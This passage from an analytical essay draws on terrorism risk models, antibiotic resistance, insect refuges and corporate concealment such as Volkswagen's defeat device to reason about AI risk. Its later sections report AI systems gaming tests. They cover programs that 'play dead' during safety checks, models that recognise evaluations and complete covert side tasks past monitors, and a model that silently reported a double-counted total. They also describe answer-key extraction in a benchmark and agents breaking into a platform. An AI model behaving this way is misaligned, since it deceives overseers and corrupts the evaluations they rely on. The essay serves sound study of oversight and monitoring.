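which gives *θ* = 64, with 0.6 of a unit at the first site and 0.4 at the second. The opponent can then cause 64 at either site and no more. "Spread" doesn't mean everywhere, since a third site with possible damage of 50 would get nothing.

In this example, mistaking an opponent for nature is much worse than mistaking nature for an opponent. A defender who spreads protection when losses depend only on chance expects to lose 64 where 60 was possible. A defender who concentrates protection when there is an opponent loses 80 where 64 was possible. Other numbers would change the size of this difference and could reverse it.

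A base rate would be a poor guide here too. An opponent who can't see the defences before choosing does best by striking the first site 40% of the time and the second 60%. A planner who took those frequencies as fixed would calculate that a unit of protection prevents the same expected damage, 24, at either site, and might conclude that its location didn't matter. If the planner then put the whole unit at the second site, an opponent who found out would strike the first and cause the full damage of 100.

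The distinction between chance and an opponent doesn't quite match the distinction between nature and minds. A ring of dykes protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch, because the water will come in there. Raising every other stretch achieves almost nothing, so engineers spread their effort much as they would against an enemy. Water flows to the weakest point without any planning, and that is enough to make concentrated protection a mistake.

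### When defence provokes effort

So far the attacker has chosen a target but not how hard to try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let him choose both. More defence makes each attempt less likely to work, which may lead him to try harder to compensate. It also makes attacking less worthwhile, so he may instead try less or give up.

In one of their examples the probability of damage is

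*a* / (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*)),

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's investment and *c* is the security that the target had to begin with. Let *c* be 1, let effort cost the attacker one unit per unit, and let him value the damage at 500. With no investment in defence he spends about 6 units of effort. As the defence rises to 11.5, his effort roughly doubles, to 12.5. Beyond that point it falls, and when the defence reaches 49 he gives up. An attacker who values the damage at only 25 never increases his effort, and gives up once the defence reaches 1.5.

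Defence still helps throughout the first case. The probability of damage falls from 8.6% with no investment to 5% at the level of investment where the attacker tries hardest. But a planner who assumed that the attacker's effort would stay at 6 would have expected about 3.3%. According to the National Research Council, analysts who ignore an attacker's response overstate the value of a defence when he can switch to another target, and understate it when the defence deters him. Planners for natural disasters don't need to allow for either effect. The all-hazards approach to emergency planning, which favours measures that work against any kind of event, doesn't explicitly allow for them.

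Zhuang and Bier concluded that defenders should generally advertise their defences, because a defender who visibly moves first can discourage an attack. Brown and Cox also thought that credible information about countermeasures could deter attackers. A risk ranking is a different kind of information, because it may help an attacker choose a target by showing him what the defender worries about. Publishing risk information is nearly always sound advice for floods, but if AI systems could act on what they read, the advice would need to distinguish information about defences from risk rankings.

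### The defence of probabilities

Part of the dispute was about the department's 2006 assessment of biological threats. It represented an attack as an event tree, a chain of branching steps with a probability at each branch, and it treated the terrorists' own decisions as random branches. A National Research Council committee criticized this approach in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its 2008 report *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The committee objected that the probabilities did not depend on how much damage each choice would do, although terrorists choose with the damage in mind. It wanted the tree to represent these choices as decisions by an opponent who tries to achieve as much as possible.

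Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They named terrorists' ability to adapt as a major challenge and suggested game theory and other tools to deal with it. Their central point was that an analyst's probability expresses what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a storm or a person. They wrote, in the passage that Brown and Cox attacked, that there was "no fundamental difference" between the two cases in how probabilities depend on knowledge. On this view, expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, even though terrorists don't act at random.

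This view has considerable merit, since people do form reasonable odds on what others will do. Brown and Cox accepted that the logic seems impeccable for someone deciding alone, and their own example can even support using such odds. A defender who knew that the attacker could investigate plan B would assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, apply the ordinary formula, and find that splitting the protection saves 576,000 lives. The mistake was to calculate the odds from the defender's information and then hold them fixed. Probabilities that depend on the chosen defence and on what the attacker might learn avoid this mistake, but they are much harder to estimate.

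Other work from 2010 took a middle position. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a model in which the defender invests, the attacker chooses an action and the defender then responds. It uses probabilities only for matters such as whether anyone detects the attack. The National Research Council recommended exploring alternatives to fixed probabilities, including game theory and probabilities that analysts update as they observe an opponent's behaviour. But it acknowledged that fully game-theoretic methods weren't yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

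The evidence on both sides is thin. Brown and Cox used invented numbers, and so did Parnell and colleagues. Zhuang and Bier offered their model for qualitative insight and didn't expect anyone to base specific decisions on it. These examples prove that fixed probabilities can mislead a defender, but they can't establish how often this happens or how much it has cost any government.

### From terrorists to AI systems

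All of these models need something that counts as an attack. Even in Zhuang and Bier's, where effort varies continuously, the target ends up either completely damaged or unharmed. Christiano's "bang" might fit, since it ends in an event, but his "whimper" has no attack, and neither does most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. One could replace the sites with institutions, such as courts, elections and research laboratories, and the damage with a partial loss of human influence over each. Golany and colleagues' arithmetic would still work, but somebody would have to supply figures for human influence in place of 100 and 80.

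The models also need an opponent with goals. The 2008 committee assumed that terrorists try to maximise what the defender tries to minimise, and it could point to a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. There is no such manual for a misaligned AI system, whose goals might be unknown even to its developers. Worst-case reasoning can still limit the loss when the goals are unknown. In the two-site example, the 0.6/0.4 split limits the loss to 64 whatever the opponent wants. The committee similarly expected the defender to do better if terrorists had some other aim.

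Zhuang and Bier's results are harder to carry over. Whether more defence provokes an attacker or discourages him depends on how much he values the damage and how much he minds the effort. Nobody knows what would correspond to either quantity for an AI system. Their model also assumes that each side knows the other's values and options, although they doubted that relaxing this assumption would change the results much. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of shared knowledge. But the defender still needs a way to judge what the opponent is likely to do.

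A more basic uncertainty is whether there is an opponent at all. The terrorism models are built on the assumption that there is one, but much of the disagreement about AI is over this question. The two-site example suggests that defenders may not have to settle it first. Suppose an opponent will respond to the defences with probability *q*, and otherwise chance picks a site. Concentrating everything on the first site then gives an expected loss of 60 + 20*q*, while the 0.6/0.4 split gives 64 in either case. The split is better whenever *q* is above 0.2, and no other division does better. The 0.2 comes from invented numbers and has no meaning for AI. But someone who thinks an opponent unlikely might still have good reason to plan for one, if they would lose little by doing so.

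The cost of protection may not be low for AI, because restricting an AI system means giving up some of its work as well as spending money. A terrorist does nothing useful for the defender, so protection costs only money. The defender in these models is also a single decision-maker with one budget, whereas AI safeguards depend on companies and governments that compete with one another. However, developers can run the same AI system thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which no one can do with a terrorist cell. The models leave out this source of information for defenders.

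The advice to spread protection might apply even if no AI system ever opposes anyone. Competition can favour the countries with the weakest limits on AI, much as floodwater comes over the lowest stretch of a dyke. Concentrating safeguards in the few places that already take them seriously would then be the same mistake as raising every stretch of the dyke but one.

Neither of Wiener's devils quite describes this kind of pressure. It has no policy to keep secret, but unlike the Augustinian devil, it isn't defeated for good by a rule, because whatever slips past the rule tends to spread. Wiener came close to describing it a few pages later, when he discussed a learning machine designed by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. The machine starts out more or less at random. Its unstable arrangements soon disappear and its stable ones last, so it comes to look purposeful although nobody gave it a purpose.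 Wiener compared this to Darwin's natural selection, which can produce something that behaves like an opponent without any intention to oppose.

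## The case for precedents that adapt or conceal

Antibiotic resistance is a slow disaster driven by natural selection of the kind Wiener described. It has built up over decades with no moment of impact, and the drugs people use against bacteria make it worse. In other slow disasters, people who understood the danger hid it. A simple contrast between passive nature and active AI leaves out both kinds of case, which may be better precedents for AI than drought.

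AI researchers have made parts of this case. Some argue that competition acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms, and others compare Volkswagen's emissions software to AI systems that behave well only when tested. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) suggests that decades of work on antibiotic resistance and counter-insurgency could guide thinking about large populations of AI systems. The comparisons with insect-resistant crops, Exxon's forecasts and a North Carolina law are inferences from those cases, not arguments these researchers made.

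### Resistance without planning

Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without intending to. The few that survive a dose, often because of a chance mutation, have the food and space to themselves. Their descendants inherit the mutation, so the next dose of the same drug works less well.

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, built a dish in which people can watch this happen. It measured 120 by 60 centimetres and held bands of jelly, with no antibiotic in the outer bands and increasing doses towards the middle. With trimethoprim, the doses rose tenfold from band to band, from 3 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing to 3,000 times. With ciprofloxacin, they rose from 20 times the stopping dose to 20,000 times.

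The bacteria used up the nutrients around them and swam on until they reached a band where they couldn't grow. They stayed there until a mutant appeared that could grow in it, and its descendants fanned out as far as the next boundary. They covered the strongest band in 10 days when the drug was trimethoprim and 12 when it was ciprofloxacin. Samples from that band tolerated 10,000 times more trimethoprim, or 100,000 times more ciprofloxacin, than their ancestors had.

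In a second experiment, the bacteria couldn't go straight from no drug to a very high dose. They could get there through a single band of intermediate strength, unless that band was itself too strong. Partly resistant mutants multiplied in the band, and their greater numbers made a further mutation more likely. This is a problem for the advice to respond to a slow hazard in stages, starting with modest measures, because a weak dose can help bacteria survive a strong one later. Flood defences don't have this problem, since a low dyke doesn't help the sea get over a higher one.

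Some of the most resistant bacteria appeared behind the front, where other bacteria blocked their spread. When Baym and colleagues moved a few of these bacteria ahead of the front, they grew at doses that had stopped the bacteria there. Anyone who judged the population by its front would have underestimated the resistance it already contained.

Other laboratories have had similar results. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, bacteria reached the highest of five doses within nine days and became more than 400 times as resistant. But the dish simplifies what happens in a hospital. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which used a smaller dish, followed only one laboratory strain and only mutations in the bacteria's own chromosomes, whereas bacteria in patients also pass resistance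 genes to one another.

The main estimates of deaths come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues' *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024). *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, a review that cites the study, gives 4.71 million deaths involving resistant infections in 2021. Resistance directly caused 1.14 million of these, meaning that the patients would have lived if the drugs had worked. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary on the study, puts the forecast for 2050 at more than 8.2 million deaths a year involving resistance. It also notes that deaths among children under five have more than halved since 1990, while deaths among people over 70 have risen by 80%.

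Resistance is still easier to monitor than a hidden opponent. Bacteria adapt to treatment, but they don't change their behavior because someone is testing them. A strain that survives a drug in a patient will generally also survive it in a laboratory dish, so doctors can test for resistance and mostly trust the result.

### Refuges for susceptible insects

Farmers have a defence against insect pests that takes adaptation into account. Since 1996 they have planted crops, mainly cotton and maize, that produce insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). These plantings totalled more than a billion hectares by 2019, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*. If a Bt crop kills nearly every insect that eats it, the few survivors are resistant and can mate only with each other.

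A refuge is a nearby area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive. As *Early Warning of Cotton Bollworm Resistance Associated with Intensive Planting* explains, most of the rare resistant insects should mate with susceptible ones from the refuge. If the crop contains enough toxin, it will kill nearly all the offspring of these matings.

An invented example shows how much the refuge and the dose matter. Suppose a million larvae hatch, one in a thousand copies of a gene is resistant, and an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the crop. About one larva in the million has two. Without a refuge, only larvae with two resistant copies survive, so every copy of the gene in the next generation is resistant. If 5% of the larvae hatch on a refuge, about 50,000 mostly susceptible insects also survive, and the resistant share of gene copies rises only from 0.1% to 0.102%. But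 if the toxin is so weak that half the larvae with one resistant copy survive on the crop, the share rises to about 1% in one generation, even with the refuge.

Field results are mixed. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* reports that cases in which pests became resistant enough to make a Bt crop noticeably less useful rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, across 11 pest species in seven countries. But *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, a review of 161 studies from 20 countries, found that most pest populations were still susceptible, and listed abundant refuges among the factors that delay resistance. Refuges can at best delay resistance, but the cotton bollworm study reports that they helped even when resistance was dominant, which is a harder case because a single copy of the resistance gene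 protects the insect.

Refuges also depend on farmers accepting losses. A farmer who plants a refuge loses some of that crop to insects, while every farm in the area benefits, so each farmer has a reason to leave the planting to the neighbours. Regulators therefore require refuges, as *Strong oviposition preference for Bt over non-Bt maize in Spodoptera frugiperda* describes. The same study found that fall armyworm moths prefer to lay their eggs on Bt maize, which could leave a refuge with too few of the susceptible insects it should supply.

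AI models don't mate, so refuges have no direct counterpart in AI. The more general idea is to keep part of a population free of the pressure that drives adaptation. For AI, this could mean keeping some tests out of training, so that training never rewards a model for passing them. But developers also use tests to decide which models to release, and a test used this way selects among models even if no one trains on it.

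### Selection for passing checks

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens safety measures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, so the term describes an effect, not a motive. Its examples include AI systems that help build more intelligent systems whose workings are harder for people to understand. The argument assumes little more than that many developers build different systems and that competition determines which kinds become common.

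Chassang studied this process in a simulated economy of AI farmers. Each farmer relies on a language model and a short list of principles called a "constitution". Some farmers grow hops and others barley, and they must trade to make beer. Each farmer sends part of its beer to humans and uses the rest to take over vacant farms, so one that sends half expands half as fast as one that sends nothing. Between rounds, the farmers revise their constitutions to become more productive.

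Farmers who were simply generous soon lost out to selfish ones. When farmers refused to trade with anyone who didn't share, humans kept receiving beer for longer, but the arrangement eventually collapsed. It lasted longest when farmers shared and enforced the rule only while enough others did the same.

The simulation leaves out all human control, so it can't show how likely this is in practice. It also lets each farmer read its partner's constitution before trading. That rules out the case a safety inspector would worry about most, in which a farmer's constitution promises generosity but the farmer keeps the beer.

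An experiment with evolving programs, described in *AI Deception* (2023), came closer to this. Researchers used a safety test to eliminate variants that copied themselves too fast, but the programs evolved to "play dead", copying themselves slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. None of them planned this. Programs that copied themselves quickly only outside the test survived because the test couldn't detect them.

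Training and sales might act on commercial AI in a similar way. Developers keep the versions that score well, and customers buy the ones that pass their checks. As in Christiano's account of influence-seeking, scores don't reveal whether a system behaves well everywhere or only in situations resembling a test. Selection favours the second kind of system only if behaving well everywhere is a disadvantage. It often is, since an AI agent that always stops to ask permission will finish fewer jobs than one that stops only when someone is checking.

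The comparison with bacteria is also weaker because developers choose what to train, can examine a model's internal workings and can withdraw it, whereas nobody chooses which bacteria to breed in a hospital. Training a model is more like breeding dogs. Breeders sometimes get bad hips, but they also get most of the traits they wanted. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* itself acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could stop the competition. Deliberate choice helps least, however, with traits that developers can't see, such as behaviour that appears only outside tests.

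### People with a reason to hide a disaster

Disaster researchers have long argued that people help to cause "natural" disasters. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Rousseau suggested to Voltaire that the density of the city's population had added to the destruction. In *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976), Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued that disasters in general had become more frequent without any change in climate or geology large enough to explain the increase, and that the more likely cause was that more people had become vulnerable.

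If people's choices cause much of the damage, someone may profit from those choices and prefer that others not see the danger. One example is a landowner selling plots on a flood plain. This argument goes further than the 1976 article, which was about vulnerability, not deception.

Tobacco companies are the best-known example of manufactured doubt. For decades, they publicly disputed the link between smoking and cancer while their own researchers took it seriously. In the 1990s a paralegal leaked internal papers from one company, and lawsuits by US states then forced the industry to release millions of pages.

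For oil companies, a more exact comparison is possible, because forecasts of warming contain numbers. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected all 16 known projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported in 12 documents between 1977 and 2003. Ten agreed with the warming that followed, within the margin of error. If each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 did, so the study gives the share of accurate projections as 63–83%. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, much the same as scientists elsewhere.

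ExxonMobil's public position was different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions". Investigative journalists exposed the contradiction in 2015 by uncovering internal memos. The science wasn't entirely secret, since five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers. But few people read such papers, and many more heard the chief executive. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so their account of motives should be treated with some caution, but anyone can check their figures against the documents.

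Carbon dioxide warmed the planet regardless of what ExxonMobil said about it. Although the physical cause was passive, people with a stake in it distorted the public's view. The same could happen with AI even if no AI system ever hid anything.

### North Carolina's sea-level law

In 2010 scientists who advised North Carolina's coastal commission recommended that the state prepare for 39 inches (about a metre) of sea-level rise by 2100. This was more than triple the historic rate, according to Coastal Review (2012). Developers and some coastal counties attacked the science and feared that regulation would stifle growth. Good Morning America also reported fears that home insurance would cost more.

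The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Study and Modify Certain Coastal Management Policies* (2012) barred the commission from defining any rate of sea-level change for regulatory purposes before July 2016. It also ordered a new scientific review, which had to consider whether sea level might fall or stop rising. An earlier draft, House Bill 819, had restricted local ordinances too, but the final law let counties and towns set their own rates. Some later accounts missed this. *Good News for North Carolina Coasts*, published by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, reads as if counties had also had to wait until 2016.

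Legislators debated the plan and voted on it in public, so nobody had to uncover it. Hundreds of news reports covered the bill, and the comedian Stephen Colbert mocked it on television. Despite this exposure, the governor let it become law without her signature, and for nearly four years the state could not set an official rate.

This case is a problem for the lesson about publishing risk information. People who expected to lose money because of the forecast changed what the state could officially say, even though the forecast had no effect on the sea itself. People who have invested in AI might oppose a published estimate of AI risk in the same way.

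### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests emissions by running a car through a fixed routine in a laboratory. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the cars' software recognised this routine from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, then turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the United States.

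The agency's routine checks had found nothing wrong. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, then commissioned West Virginia University to road-test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens. The results led the EPA and California's regulator, CARB, to investigate. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after the two regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

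Further facts came out slowly. In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using similar software in some larger diesel models from 2014 onwards, and company officials then said all its larger American diesels had contained it since 2009. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

The legal name for such software is a "defeat device", and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) extends the term to AI. The definition requires that some feature of the input differ between testing and normal use, that the system's behaviour change with that feature without anyone declaring it, and that the average result on the test's stated measure be better in testing than in normal use. A model that refuses a request and openly says it looks like a test doesn't qualify, because the reason for its behaviour is visible.

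The definition doesn't require intent. Ferrara argued that rewarding models for good test results in training can also make them better at recognising tests, so a defeat device could emerge without anyone installing it. *AI Deception* compares AI systems that cheat safety tests with Volkswagen's cars. In experiments, some AI models have behaved differently when they were being tested. But people at Volkswagen wrote and installed the software, so some people knew about it.

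### What would expose an AI system

Bacteria adapt without planning. People who conceal something do plan, but they leave documents, have colleagues who may turn against them, and face penalties if a court finds out. An AI system that concealed something would share only some of these weaknesses.

An AI failure would probably leave documents. Many AI systems write out their reasoning, and developers can keep logs of what they do. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used message boards, and investigators could later study the messages. But there may be no equivalent of the secret memo. If test-specific behaviour emerged in training, it might exist only as a pattern spread across billions of numbers inside the model and might never appear in the model's written reasoning.

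Defectors are less likely among AIs than among people. The tobacco paralegal could break with the company because he had a mind and interests of his own, whereas copies of one AI model share the same training and may behave alike. Different models might report one another, much as Chassang's farmers refuse to trade with selfish partners. But Chassang also thought it plausible that, in the Hugging Face attack, agents that had gone astray persuaded others to join them.

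A court can punish the company that built an AI system, though it can't usefully fine or imprison the system itself. The risk of punishment gives the company a reason to look for concealment before somebody else finds it.

Volkswagen's emissions cheating first came to light when researchers measured exhaust under conditions that the cars' software didn't recognise as a test. The same approach could work on an AI system if people could observe its ordinary work without giving it any sign that they were watching.

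### AI companies as interested parties

AI companies are more like the human concealers than AI systems are. They keep internal documents, employ people who could talk to journalists, and could lose money in court. They also employ many of the people who best understand the dangers of their products, as Exxon did. Kulveit and colleagues noted that these companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation. None of this shows that they are hiding anything, but for a long time outsiders had no proof that Exxon was either, because they hadn't seen its memos.

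There is little evidence about how AI developers actually behave. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to compare their answers. It briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version of Llama-4 Maverick to the public. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of the rules hadn't matched its expectations, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its policy. Ferrara classed this as a defeat device. That seems a little strong, since the word "Experimental" hinted at a difference, and a misleading ranking did far less harm than half a million polluting cars. People could discover the discrepancy because they could compare the submitted model with the public version.

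Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI published its own technical report on the Hugging Face attack, while Exxon's memos stayed private for decades. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so the report is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a problem nobody else knew about.

Tobacco, oil and car companies are better precedents than any natural hazard for deliberate concealment by AI companies. Bacteria and crop pests are better precedents for what selection might do to the AI systems themselves. The two kinds of case could also combine in a way that none of the precedents covers. A developer might honestly certify a model that had acquired test-specific behaviour in training, because nobody at the company knew about it, and so no leaked memo or whistleblower could reveal it.

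A law that punishes only companies that knew about a problem would discourage AI developers from looking closely, since they might find something they had to report. Ferrara pointed out that emissions law combines strict liability, which doesn't depend on what the company knew, with continued testing after a car goes on sale. The same combination would give AI developers a reason to look for concealment they hadn't intended.

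## Do warning signs stay reliable when the source can react?

A developer looking for hidden behaviour needs measurements that the behaviour can't distort. People who monitor slow natural hazards usually have such measurements, because rainfall and sea level don't change when someone measures them.

### Insurance that pays on rainfall

Index insurance depends on a measurement that neither the insurer nor the insured can influence. Ordinary crop insurance pays for what a farmer loses, so an insured farmer has less reason to weed or irrigate, and the insurer has to pay someone to inspect the field. Index insurance instead pays according to a measurement such as rainfall at a nearby weather station. A policy might pay nothing if at least 300 mm of rain falls in the season, the full sum if 100 mm or less falls, and a proportional amount in between, so that 200 mm brings half. Because neither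 the farmer nor the insurer can change the rainfall, they don't have to trust each other about the harvest. A farmer who saves half the crop by carrying water to it receives the same payout as one who gives up, so insured farmers still have a reason to tend their crops.

Drought insurance that pays out based on rainfall at a weather station can misjudge a farmer's loss. If a storm soaks the station but misses a farm ten kilometres away, the farmer can lose the crop and receive nothing. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Inspecting every field would estimate each loss more accurately, but farmers could influence the estimate.

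Someone can still tamper with the instrument. An insured farmer could cover the rain gauge to make it record a drought. Insurers can lock the gauge or check it against satellite data, and rain can't respond to these precautions. An AI system might be able to alter the instruments that monitor it, or recognise when someone is reading them.

### Slow recovery as a warning

A gauge shows how bad things are now. Some systems have tipping points, where a little more stress causes an abrupt change that is hard to reverse. For example, fertiliser running off farmland can suddenly turn a clear lake murky. The lake's average state may barely change beforehand, so scientists look for a subtler sign. Systems approaching a tipping point often take longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down.

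A simple model shows why this is measurable. Let *x*(*t*) be the system's distance from its normal state at time *t*, and suppose that

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise.

Here *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise consists of random shocks with variance *s*². A disturbance shrinks by half in one step when *a* is 0.5, and in between six and seven steps when *a* is 0.9. If *a* reaches 1, the system no longer tends to return to normal.

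Multiplying *x* by *a* multiplies its variance by *a*², and each new shock adds *s*². Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance *V* must therefore satisfy *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives

*V* = *s*² / (1 − *a*²).

The variance roughly quadruples, from 1.33*s*² at *a* = 0.5 to 5.26*s*² at *a* = 0.9, although the shocks are no larger. Each reading also resembles the one before it more closely, because the correlation between neighbouring readings equals *a*.

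This method produces false alarms. If the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as fast as before. Checking the correlation as well catches that mistake unless the shocks have also become more persistent, for instance because wet years have started to follow one another. Researchers who search only the records of systems that collapsed will also find some in which the variance rose by chance.

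It also misses some collapses. A single large shock can push a system past its tipping point while *a* is still 0.5, and some systems change abruptly without slowing down first. Even when the signal is present, it gets harder to measure as the danger grows, because neighbouring readings become more alike and each adds less information. For estimating the variance, 100 readings are equivalent to about 60 independent ones at *a* = 0.5 but only about ten at *a* = 0.9.

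These errors can all occur even when the source doesn't react. But suppose that software corrects the system by removing 0.4 · *x*(*t*) at each step. A system with *a* = 0.9 now behaves as if *a* were 0.5, and the variance falls from 5.26*s*² to 1.33*s*². The system would look healthy to an observer, but it would go back to recovering slowly as soon as the software failed. AI systems that smoothed out shortages in a supply chain could similarly hide growing fragility without deceiving anyone. The society Christiano describes, which is good at fixing small failures, has much the same problem.

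### What a quiet gauge is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that a test for it never gives a false alarm. If *d* is the share of real cases that the test catches, the chance that the problem exists after a quiet result is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9).

If a test catches 90% of cases, a quiet result lowers the probability that a problem exists from 10% to 1.1%. If concealment reduces the detection rate to 20%, a quiet result lowers it only to 8.2%. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should put the probability at 4.8% after a quiet result.

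More testing may not help.

| Results | Test catches 90% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet result | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Five quiet results, with independent chances of detection | about 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| Five quiet results, with the same blind spot each time | 1.1% | 8.2% |

Repeated readings of a faulty rain gauge can average out random errors. But a system that recognises a kind of test will probably recognise it the next time too, so a thousand results with no warning signs might provide little more evidence than one. As with the patient attacker who waits for a good opportunity, the absence of warning signs is weakest as evidence when the opponent is most capable.

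These figures affect how to interpret reports such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the AI model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic monitored the model inside the company and found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, but no evasion of oversight. How reassuring that is depends on how much evasion the monitoring would have caught.

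Developers can test whether warning signs stay reliable by asking a model to hide something. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. In a second test, set in realistic software environments, it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, because the monitor caught nearly all the covert tasks the model completed.

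These results are encouraging, but they aren't quite detection rates. Some attempts in SHADE-Arena may have failed because the side task was hard, not because the monitor detected them. A bigger problem is that a model that deliberately hid its actions badly would make the monitor look better than it is. Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from other tests, on biological weapons, hacking and AI research, for deliberate underperformance and generally saw no signs that it had affected the results. In 16 of the 18 transcripts that an automated grader flagged, the model had found a way to score extra points and declined to use it.

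Some of these instruments are also AI models closely related to the one they measure. For its broad audit of Opus 5's behaviour, Anthropic used two earlier Claude models as investigators and a third as the judge. If the models share a blind spot, they could all overlook the same thing.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the two organisations also found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test and more often when they weren't. Part of the apparent success of training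 against covert behaviour therefore seems to have come from models noticing that they were in a test.

Researchers usually estimate evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. These counts show no steady trend across 2026 models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Opus 5, released a few weeks later, mentioned it less often than the models Anthropic compared it with, and Anthropic said it was unclear why. The counts also miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic wrote of an earlier 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, that its awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

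The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on Opus 5, and Anthropic printed the results verbatim. AISI had found ways to make its tests more realistic. In one test of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of cases. In another, AISI gave it the start of a record in which it had already begun to sabotage the research, and it mentioned a possible test in 2.8% of cases.

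AISI then directly asked models to distinguish records of real use from imitations of those records. It showed them the records in pairs, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Told real records from imitations | Actively continued sabotage that had already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
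| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 has the best behaviour in the table and is also the best at spotting an imitation. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce this result, but so would one that is both more capable and better behaved. The other rows don't support a simple link between spotting imitations and behaving well, since Mythos 5 was second-best at spotting them but behaved far worse than the rest. AISI concluded that it couldn't be confident that good results in its tests represented behaviour in real use.

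Examining a model's internal activity is one way to detect what it leaves out of its writing. Anthropic did this for transcripts its monitoring had flagged, using a tool that translates internal activity into short phrases. In one transcript, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses, and its instructions didn't mention grading. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", and the final report gave the double-counted total with no note. The tool's translations may be inaccurate, but the omission can be checked in the report.

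Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with tests and see whether behaviour gets worse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, describes such an experiment. It puts the model's awareness of being tested at about 29% by internal measures. With the signals suppressed, the model became more willing to help with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still misbehaved less than two older models did without suppression. For this model, at least, good behaviour in tests doesn't seem to have come mainly from recognising that it was being tested.

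### One model, three readings

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts when estimating the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.

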